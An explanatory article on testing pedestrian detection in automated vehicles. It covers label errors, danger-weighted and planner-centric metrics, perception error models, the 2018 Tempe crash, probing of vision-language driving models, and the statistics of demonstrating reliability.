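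Penquitt and colleagues compared such methods on the real errors they had found. The simplest method, which ranks the detector's false alarms by confidence, performed best. On COCO it found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. Loss inspection found 31% of the errors, with a precision of 14%. But loss inspection ran on a different detector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking method. Its precision also depends on how far down the list reviewers go, which may explain part of the gap between 14% and the earlier 71.5%.

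### Reviews that favour the model

Tools of this kind send reviewers to places where the model and the labels disagree, so errors that both share go unreviewed. In the example, suppose a reviewer checks every disagreement and makes no mistakes. She deletes the 50 spurious labels and adds labels for the 40 pedestrians that only the model had found. The test set now has 9,990 correct labels, and the model misses 100 of them, so the measured miss rate falls from 1.5% to 1.0%. The true rate is still 1.6%, so the corrections have moved the measured rate further from it.

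How many label errors stay hidden depends on the detector. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, 330 clearly recognisable pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall had a missing or badly placed label. Checking the boxes from YOLOX revealed 186 of these errors, and checking those from Cascade R-CNN revealed 260. When smaller pedestrians were included, up to 66% of the errors were missed. Penquitt and colleagues later used a more general detector, Grounding DINO, and its false alarms covered at least 98% of the label errors in each dataset. But reviewers would have had to check roughly 50 to 250 boxes for each error they found.

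People can also accept suggestions too readily. When annotators saw a proposed class along with the box, they were on average 17 percentage points more likely to choose that class for kitchen objects in COCO, and 7 points more likely for objects in Pascal VOC. Penquitt and colleagues found no such effect on KITTI.

### Training on wrong labels

Wrong labels also affect what a detector learns. In a 2023 conference paper, *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues put five kinds of fault into training labels for real traffic, simulated traffic and chest X-rays. A single fault in 10% or 30% of the images made no significant difference. In the real traffic images, the 10% rate affected only 1.4% of the labels.

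Chan and colleagues found that faults in 10% or 30% of all labels lowered performance for every kind of fault except redundant boxes, which did little harm. Average precision captured only part of the damage. When 10% of the traffic labels had the wrong class, a YOLO detector's mAP fell from 0.43 to 0.39, while a score that penalises confusing a person with a train more than confusing a bus with a truck fell from 0.49 to 0.34. Combining three detectors by majority vote was the most robust of the remedies they tried, scoring 34% higher on average than the single detectors.

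These faults were random, whereas annotators tend to overlook the same kinds of small or half-hidden objects. A network can learn to repeat regular errors like these because, unlike random ones, they are predictable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller ranked 34 classifiers on the ImageNet images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the wrong labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The choice of images may have exaggerated the reversal, because a ResNet had flagged them and suggested the corrections. Still, the large network had learned to repeat some of the annotators' mistakes.

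Detectors trained on KITTI show a similar effect. Three trained on its original labels had an AP of 65 to 79 on those labels but only about 27 on the new labels from Penquitt and colleagues. Three general-purpose detectors, which find objects from a written class name, did slightly to considerably better on the new labels. Grounding DINO, for example, rose from 29 to 39. The first three had probably learned to leave out what KITTI's annotators left out. The annotators did this partly by convention in the "don't care" regions, but such a detector would still fail to report the people there to a car that used it.

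### Labels from a stronger model

Many teams let a model produce some or all of the labels. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025), for instance, uses hand-drawn boxes but extracts each pedestrian's body pose with existing software. A labelling model can be larger and slower than the one in the car, and it can use the whole recording. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the model can track her backwards through the recording and label her in earlier images where she was barely visible.

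The labels are still predictions, and the labelling model may have the same weaknesses as the model under test. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a recording. The labelling model misses 50 of them, and the tested model misses 100. The measured miss rate depends on how many pedestrians both overlook:

| Pedestrians both models miss | Misses on the list | Labels | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
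| 5 | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |
| 40 | 60 | 950 | 6.3% |

If the two models fail independently, they share about five missed pedestrians, and the measured miss rate matches the true rate of 10%. If they share 40, the tested model looks much better than it is. A large overlap is plausible when both models use the same camera images, were trained on the same labels, or started from the same pretrained network. A more accurate labelling model helps, but the pedestrians it still misses are likely to be the hardest to detect, so the tested model will probably miss them too.

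Labels derived from an existing dataset also inherit its errors. *Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset for person detection on small devices, took its labels from Open Images. Correcting all of them was too expensive, so people relabeled only the validation and test sets. Wrong training labels may make a detector worse, and wrong test labels can keep the team from noticing.

### Independent checks

An independent check must be able to find an object that both the model and the original annotators overlooked. The simplest is to draw a random sample of images and have people label them from scratch, without showing them any predictions or existing labels. Two people working separately also give an estimate of what both missed. If the first marks 900 pedestrians, the second marks 880, and 840 are the same, they have found 940 between them. If their oversights are independent, the total is about

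900 × 880 / 840 ≈ 943

so about three pedestrians are missing from both lists. In practice the number will usually be higher, because a pedestrian who is hard to see for one person is also hard to see for the other. Penquitt and colleagues instead showed each annotator the points that others had already marked. This finds more objects but rules out the calculation. Even after this effort, experts judged that the new labels still missed between 4% and 12% of visible objects, depending on the dataset.

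Quick checks of labels can add errors. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, asking 11 people "Is the object a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds of work per box and introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, with extra answers for doubtful cases, took about twice as long and introduced far fewer.

A second sensor can reveal people who aren't visible in the camera image. A thermal camera shows a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, and lidar measures the distance that a camera can only estimate. The second sensor has to be well aligned with the first, or it will add misplaced labels. It also doesn't help in conditions that affect both sensors, as dense fog does with a camera and lidar.

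In a staged scene, the testers know who is there before anyone looks at the data. They place people or dummies on a closed track and record their positions with satellite receivers accurate to a few centimetres. They can stage only a few situations, and only ones they think of. But staged scenes can also test the labelling. The team sends the recordings through its normal labelling process without revealing the positions, then counts the people missed by the labels, by the detector, and by both. The last count directly measures the shared blind spot, at least for the staged conditions.

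## Which perception errors endanger anyone?

Even with perfect labels, an error list gives the same weight to a missed pedestrian who is in no danger and to one the car is about to hit. What separates them is the car's stopping distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car travels 6.9 metres before the brakes act and 13.8 metres while braking, about 21 metres in all.

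Suppose a pedestrian standing in the lane comes into view at 60 metres, and the detector misses her for one second. The car is then 46 metres away and can stop with 25 metres to spare. If the one-second miss begins at 30 metres, the car is only 16 metres away when it ends, and it hits her at about 29 km/h. At ten images a second, both cases count as ten misses. From 30 metres, the detector could miss her in at most six images in a row and still leave the car just enough room to stop.

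### Weighting objects by danger

One remedy is to keep the usual matching of predictions and labels but count dangerous objects more heavily. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a criticality between 0 and 1. They assume that the car and the object keep their current velocities, and calculate the distance between them now, the distance at which the object will pass closest to the car, and the time until then. The engineer sets a limit for each, and the same curve turns all three into scores:

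score = max(0, 1 − (value / limit)²)

criticality = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − passing score) × (1 − time score)

With limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a vehicle that is 24 metres away and will pass at 12 metres in 6 seconds scores 0.36, 0.64 and 0.44. Its criticality is 0.87. Recall and precision then add up criticalities instead of counting objects:

safety-weighted recall = predicted criticality of hits / (true criticality of hits + true criticality of misses)

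reliability-weighted precision = true criticality of hits / (predicted criticality of hits + predicted criticality of false alarms)

The predicted values use the detector's own estimates of position and speed, and both ratios are capped at 1. "Reliability" here means driving without needless interruptions.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on the cars in the nuScenes driving dataset, using 1,500 combinations of limits. When a predicted box had to lie within half a metre of the label, the weighted ranking differed from the ranking by average precision in 567 of the combinations. With a tolerance of four metres, it differed in 1,425. Under some of these settings, the detector with the highest average precision did not come first in the weighted ranking. The choice of metric can therefore change which detector a team buys, but the experiment doesn't show which ranking is better,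 because nobody drove with the detectors.

The formulas also have weaknesses. An object on an exact collision course has a passing distance of zero, so its passing score and criticality are both 1, however far away it is. The pedestrians at 46 and 16 metres would count equally. Overestimating one object's criticality can also offset missing another. If two objects each have a criticality of 0.5 and the detector misses one but places the other so close that its predicted criticality is 1, safety-weighted recall is still 1. The overestimate lowers only the precision, to 0.5.

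### Comparing plans instead of boxes

A second approach leaves the weighting to the planner, the component that chooses the car's path from the list of objects. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the plan changes. They trained a neural network for this on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. For each moment in the next four seconds or so, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of a grid. The metric, called PKL, is

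PKL = Σ over future moments of D(plan from labels ‖ plan from detections)

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. In a simplified case, the planner chooses only between braking and driving on. If it brakes with a probability of 90% when it has the labels and 10% when the detector has missed a pedestrian, D is 1.76. If a missed parked car lowers the probability of braking only from 90% to 88%, D is 0.002.

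Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from the detections. PKL got worse when the vehicles were near or fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and heading, stayed roughly the same. They also used PKL to score a leading detector of the time. The detector scored worst when a false detection right in front of the car made the truck ahead seem to be reversing. In one of its best-scoring scenes, it detected several people who weren't there, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and had no reason to change its plan.

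In a survey with 730 responses on 75 scenes, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time about which set of errors was more dangerous. The survey used only scenes on which PKL and NDS disagreed, so the 79% doesn't measure how often the two metrics differ. Some comments suggested that participants had not understood the task.

The calculation assumes that other road users don't react to the car during those four seconds. The planner's faults also affect the result, as the survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out. If the planner tends to ignore cyclists, the calculation doesn't penalize the detector for missing one.

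Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a large change of plan can be harmless and a small one disastrous. A car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there has changed its plan a lot, while a car that moves slightly to the right and hits a real cone has changed it very little. Their metric, TIP, instead uses the planner's own estimate of how good each action is. It asks how far the errors weaken the case for the action a* that would be best given the labels:

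TIP = min over actions a of [(U(a*) − U(a)) given detections − (U(a*) − U(a)) given labels]

In one of the paper's examples, hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10 points and braking hard carries a penalty of 5. The cone stands beside the car's path, so driving on carries no penalty and is 5 points better than braking. The detector wrongly places the cone in the path, which makes driving on appear 5 points worse than braking. TIP is therefore −5 − 5 = −10.

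The same paper shows that failing to detect the nearest object is not always the worst error. A car driving at 14 m/s with gentle brakes needs about 30 metres to stop. TIP gives the greatest penalty for missing a stationary vehicle at 30 metres, because the car could have just avoided that collision. At 20 metres, it would have crashed even with perfect detection. This reasoning is sound if all collisions count the same, but braking from 20 metres would still have reduced the impact speed to about 9 m/s, a large difference for the people involved.

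Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes on which TIP disagreed with another metric. They agreed with TIP in 82% of the comparisons with NDS and 61% of those with PKL. Li and Yang also followed one detector through 15 rounds of training. NDS tended to rise throughout, while TIP and PKL hardly improved after the seventh round, so the later training mostly improved aspects of detection that made no difference to the planner. Li and Yang warn that scores from different planners are not comparable. A supplier who sells one detector to two carmakers with different planners could get two different lists of the detector's most serious errors.

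Human opinion about a scene is also only a proxy for performance on the road. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator and checked which metrics predicted how well it drove. NDS correlated more strongly with driving performance than average precision did, and based on their results they advised against relying on planner-centric metrics alone. People in the survey had preferred PKL to NDS, so a metric that matches human judgement about single scenes may still predict driving performance poorly.

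### Misses that come in runs

In the stopping example, the danger depended on how long the miss lasted, which a miss rate doesn't show. Perception error models describe how errors follow one another, without simulating the camera or the network. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write the perceived world as

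PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the car's real surroundings and ε the error. They model inaccurate measurements as random noise and misses as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the object a moment ago. Two detectors with the same miss rate can then behave very differently:

| | Independent misses | Misses in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a miss after a hit | 10% | 2.2% |
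| Chance of a miss after a miss | 10% | 80% |
| Overall miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a new miss lasts at least ten images | 1 in a billion | 13% |

Real misses are likely to occur in consecutive images, because the parked car or glare that hides a pedestrian in one image is usually still there in the next.

The length of the runs can decide whether a car stays under control. In a companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the team derives a condition under which a car's deviation from its target, such as the right gap to the vehicle ahead, stays bounded on average. In one dimension, the condition requires a positive number P for each state, "seen" and "missed", such that

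aᵢ² × Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Pⱼ < Pᵢ for both states i

Here aᵢ is the factor by which the deviation changes in one time step in state i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j. Suppose the deviation shrinks by 20% per step while the detector sees the vehicle ahead and grows by 10% while it doesn't. The condition requires 1.1² times the chance of a miss after a miss to be below 1, so this chance must be under 83%. With the 80% in the table, the deviation stays bounded. With 90% and the same overall miss rate, the average squared deviation grows without limit.

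A bounded deviation can still be large enough to cause a collision. The model also treats errors as independent of the scene, but a detector misses some pedestrians because of where they are. Engineers can estimate the two probabilities from their own labelled recordings if they track each object from frame to frame and make separate estimates for conditions such as night or heavy occlusion.

### Putting errors into a simulation

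Engineers can also use error models to test a planner directly, by adding errors to a simulator's correct list of objects and watching what the car does. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. The automated car had to find a gap between five vehicles that had right of way and drove along the other road at up to 54 km/h. About half of the runs had an injected error. In those runs, the program drew the error's probability from between 1% and 50%, either once for the whole run or anew at every step.

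Without injected errors, the car collided in about 1% of runs. The table shows how each type of error multiplied the odds of a collision:

| Injected error | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| One phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
| All distances too long or too short by the same proportion | 1.46 |

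The last result was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 2.74, so this error could more than double the odds. The error did significantly reduce the smallest distance between the car and the other vehicles.

A missing vehicle was more dangerous than a phantom one in this simulation, but there was no traffic behind the automated car, so the simulation couldn't produce the rear-end collisions that needless braking can cause. Nascimento and colleagues also used a deliberately simple planner. One that kept a vehicle in memory for a second after detection failed would probably handle brief misses better. The odds ratios apply only to this planner at this intersection, so a team would have to repeat the experiment with its own planner and with errors that match its own detector's in frequency and duration. Some perception error models can't produce the phantoms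 needed for this, because they only alter objects that exist.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 investigation report, the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h.

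The system then changed its classification of her several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It treated an unknown object without a history as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path while she walked steadily into it.

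The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency manoeuvres to prevent needless braking, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. The Board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

With the delay and braking from the stopping example, the car would have needed about 38 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.9 seconds at its original speed. A correct prediction of Herzberg's path at any time in the first three and a half seconds would have left enough room.

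A test that scores each image separately would have missed most of this failure. The system had detected an object in roughly the right place, so a test that ignores class would have counted the detections as correct. A test that checks class would have recorded errors, but it would have recorded the same errors for a parked bicycle whose predicted class kept changing. To find this failure, engineers have to compare the predicted path with the object's labelled positions over the following seconds, and check how the prediction changes whenever the predicted class does.

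### Models that give no list of objects

Some newer driving models turn camera images directly into a planned path. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can answer questions about a traffic scene or recommend an action. Neither kind has to output bounding boxes that a program could match to ground-truth labels, so a wrong output doesn't show whether the model missed a pedestrian or detected her but responded incorrectly.

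In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell these apart. They tested five vision-language models, one of them in two versions, all with fewer than four billion parameters because larger ones don't run on the computers in cars. They used CARLA to create sets of images that differed in only one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's indicators was on. They asked each model about the detail, and they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activity.

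Theodoridis and colleagues call an error a perceptual failure if both the probe and the model fail, and a cognitive failure if the probe succeeds but the model gives the wrong answer. The model InternVL3.5 did little better than guessing about the indicators of a truck five metres away, although a probe on its last layer was almost always right. Better cameras or a better image-processing component would not have corrected those answers. The researchers suggest changing how training connects visual information with language.

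A pedestrian's walking direction was harder to find. In some models, the image-processing part retained some of this information at five metres, but probes found little of it in later layers. A model fine-tuned for driving showed broadly the same patterns as the others.

Probes classified whether a pedestrian was present almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, but less accurately at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, the pedestrian filled only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. A car travelling at 50 km/h has to recognise a pedestrian at about this distance to stop comfortably.

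A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers shifted the model's internal activity along the direction the probe had learned. In one example, a model that had described a person crossing a road described the same road without the person after the shift, so this direction did affect its answers. The probes also recognised pedestrians in 82% to 98% of 168 real nuScenes images, all at close range. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be stored in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

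Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, tested the step from seeing to deciding from the outside, with 6,650 multiple-choice questions about real street images. Two experienced drivers answered each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The two closed models they tested, both from 2025 and since replaced by much stronger ones, scored as follows:

| Question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
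|---|---|---|
| Which object matters most for the decision? | 67% | 63% |
| What state is a given object in? | 74% | 74% |
| What are the weather and light like? | 93% | 77% |
| Are there special factors, such as roadworks? | 46% | 26% |
| What is the best action? | 57% | 49% |
| How safe is a given action? | 52% | 55% |

The models were better at recognising objects than at choosing actions. For the two Qwen models that the paper examines in detail, correlations between scores on the different tasks were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so recognising the important object was at most weakly related to choosing the right action. This is consistent with cognitive failure but doesn't prove it, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly and some decisions don't depend on the important object.

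Tang and colleagues also tested models on 60 pairs of very similar scenes. If success on each image were independent, a model with 50% accuracy would get both right in 25% of pairs. Almost all models got both right less often than this calculation predicts. That would happen if a model gave both images the same answer when a small detail called for different actions.

They also looked for errors in the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Faulty logic was most common, followed by overlooked details and invented objects. Some correct answers also came with faulty reasoning. Written reasoning can suggest where to look for failures, but it may not match the process that produced the answer.

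### What labels can still check

The simplest way to check a model that plans a path directly from images is to compare its path with the one a human driver took. *A Comprehensive Review of 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls this open-loop evaluation, because the model's decisions don't affect the recording. The comparison has the same problem Li and Yang found in PKL. A model that passes an obstacle on the other side from the human may be safe, while one that stays within half a metre of the human's path may hit a cyclist. A good match also doesn't prove the model detected anyone. If all the pedestrians in a recording stay on the pavement, a model that can't detect pedestrians may plan the same path as one that can.

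Closed-loop evaluation runs the model as the driver in a simulator and counts collisions, lane departures and uncomfortable manoeuvres. The simulator records where every pedestrian is, so engineers can trace a collision back to the moment when the car should have reacted. They still need probes or questions to find out whether the model had detected the pedestrian by then.

Labels of individual objects are still useful for this, because engineers can train probes on them or turn them into questions with known answers. Engineers can also render the same scene with and without a pedestrian in the lane. If the planned path is the same in both, the model either failed to detect her or detected her without changing the plan, and a probe can help determine which. They can then repeat the test with the pedestrian at different distances to find the greatest distance at which she still changes the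 plan, and compare that with the car's stopping distance.

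## How much reliability can a test on labelled data establish?

Suppose a detector finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a labelled test. A detector that misses one in 10,000 would do the same about three times in four, so a perfect score doesn't prove a miss rate of zero. It does rule out high miss rates, and a simple formula gives an upper limit on the rate.

### The rule of three

If a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

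(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 pedestrians the limit is 0.1%, and a detector with a higher miss rate would have missed someone in more than 95% of such tests. Each miss in the test raises the limit:

| Misses in the test | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | With 3,000 pedestrians |
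|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 0.35% |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 0.57% |

A team can test modest requirements this way fairly easily. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, may miss at most 7% of the pedestrians who are close to a collision. A test with 1,000 independent pedestrians and 50 misses would put the miss rate below about 6.3%, which meets the requirement. SMIRK must also avoid repeated misses in 99% of its five-image sequences, and 299 independent sequences with no repeated misses would establish that.

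### Frames from the same clip

Driving data seldom consists of independent trials. The frames of one clip mostly show the same people in the same light, so a detector that makes no mistake in the first frame will probably make none in the rest. So if a detector makes no mistakes in 1,000 clips of 300 frames each, applying the rule of three to the 300,000 frames doesn't establish that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 frames.

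The within-clip correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if the results within a clip are no more alike than results from different clips, and 1 if all frames in a clip always have the same result. With m frames per clip and n frames in total, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.5), or about 2,000. The limit on the failure rate weakens from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 670. The formula is an approximation for a test without failures, because it describes the precision of an average.

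Longer clips hardly help. Doubling their length adds the equivalent of about three independent frames, while doubling the number of clips doubles the evidence.

If a test has no failures, the team can't use it to estimate how correlated failures are between frames of the same clip, because every frame has the same result. The team has to estimate the correlation from older detectors that did fail, or count whole clips instead of frames. If a thousand independent clips contain no failures, the share of clips with any failure is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound is too optimistic if all the clips come from a few drives in one city, because they aren't independent.

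### The rates that safety requires

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to whole cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the rate at which people died on US roads in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial and asked how many miles automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher:

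n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence, 0.95, and R is the probability of driving a mile without a death, 1 − 0.0000000109. The result is 275 million miles. The rule of three gives about the same number, 3 / 0.0000000109. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the most favourable case, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, 11 billion miles would give an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human rate.

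At ten frames per second, the 1,000 clips last a little over eight hours. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers 208 miles in that time. Driving the 275 million miles at the same speed and frame rate would produce about 400 billion images.

Aviation and rail set stricter limits. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft, and a failure probability below one in a trillion per hour for a processor in urban trains. Even at the aircraft limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

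Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out at NASA what it would take to test software to this level. If a program handles K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

If a system processes ten inputs per second and its probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, its failure probability per input, p, must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

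### Three ways around the arithmetic

Engineers have tried to shorten such tests by building several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But independence is hard to prove. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely end without a joint failure.

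In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini, who cite the experiment, explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version. For the same reason, a perception model and its runtime monitor may not fail independently.

A second approach is to fix each failure and extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini present data from a command and control system whose estimated time between failures rose by a factor of 3.7 while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can restore confidence. New faults are a particular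 problem for neural networks, because retraining can change the output for every image, including those the old version got right.

The third approach brings in other grounds for trust, such as a careful design process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much failure-free running adds for an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

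t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An observer who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify that much confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, one estimate of its chance of success in the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 92% after ten projects.

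### Rates per demand

Some systems face looser limits because they act only rarely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

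Suppose a driver needs an automatic emergency brake once in 10,000 hours, and the developers accept one failure to brake in a million hours. The brake can then fail in one of every 100 emergencies. A run of 299 independent dangerous encounters without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the brake meets this limit, and a team can stage that many on a test track.

Unlike a missed pedestrian, needless braking can happen at any moment. If the developers also accept it once in a million hours, then by the rule of three they need three million test hours without a single case. No labelled test set comes near this, so a test on labelled data can establish much more about missed pedestrians in known situations than about phantom ones on an ordinary road.

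### What driverless miles show

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't answer their question. Their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Their figure also refers to all US roads, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates.

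For more frequent events, the evidence is strong:

| Crashes over the same distance | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

With only three crashes, chance can shift the estimate a good deal. If we treat the human crash rate as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from about 85% to 99%, so even the low end is a large improvement.

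The comparison depends on how crashes are counted for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. Waymo has to report even minor contact, but people often don't call the police after a crash. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city its cars drive in, but not for the time of day.

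*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study with a similar result, compared federal reports on automated vehicles with police records for human drivers. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which employs the researchers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

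The study covered 50 million driverless miles. According to Claims Journal (2026), the rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. An average over four cities may therefore poorly predict the rate in a fifth.

Unlike a labelled test set, a fleet record reflects the effects of the planner, the brakes and the reactions of other road users. It measures harm directly, so nobody has to decide which misses matter. It also doesn't depend on labels, so a collision counts even if the detector and the annotators overlook the same kind of person.

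However, the crash record provides little evidence about perception itself. A low crash rate doesn't show how often the detector missed someone who was in no danger, or how often another driver prevented a crash. The miles also come from many software versions and cover only certain conditions. Waymo's operating cities have hardly any snow, and the cars drive only on previously mapped city roads (Quartz, 2026).

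The evidence also arrives after the cars are on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises Kalra and Paddock for considering only a car's mileage, since nobody would put a car on the road without earlier evidence. The author and colleagues instead ask how far driving raises the confidence a developer already has. Strong claims are still hard to prove, and the answer depends heavily on that starting confidence.

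### Does the test set match the road?

All these limits assume that test conditions resemble those of actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real operation, and that reliability in one environment doesn't carry over to another.

Suppose a test set has 1,900 pedestrians by day, of whom the detector misses 19, and 100 at night, of whom it misses 6. The overall miss rate is 1.25%. If 30% of the pedestrians the car will meet are out at night, the rate to expect is

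0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%

Adjusting the shares corrects the average, but the night rate is still estimated from 100 people. Its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 13%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from roughly 1.4% to 4.5%. The team would learn more from another 500 pedestrians at night than from another 5,000 by day. The calculation is also valid only if the night pedestrians in the test resemble those on the road. If the recordings come from well-lit streets and the car will drive on unlit ones, adjusting the shares cannot correct for the difference.

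Operating conditions also change after the test. People start riding a new type of scooter, winter coats change people's outlines, or a carmaker mounts the camera behind a different windscreen. A test set recorded in 2024 doesn't measure the effect of these later changes. Butler and Finelli note that a failure probability requires even more testing if it varies over time, because the team has to estimate it separately for each period.

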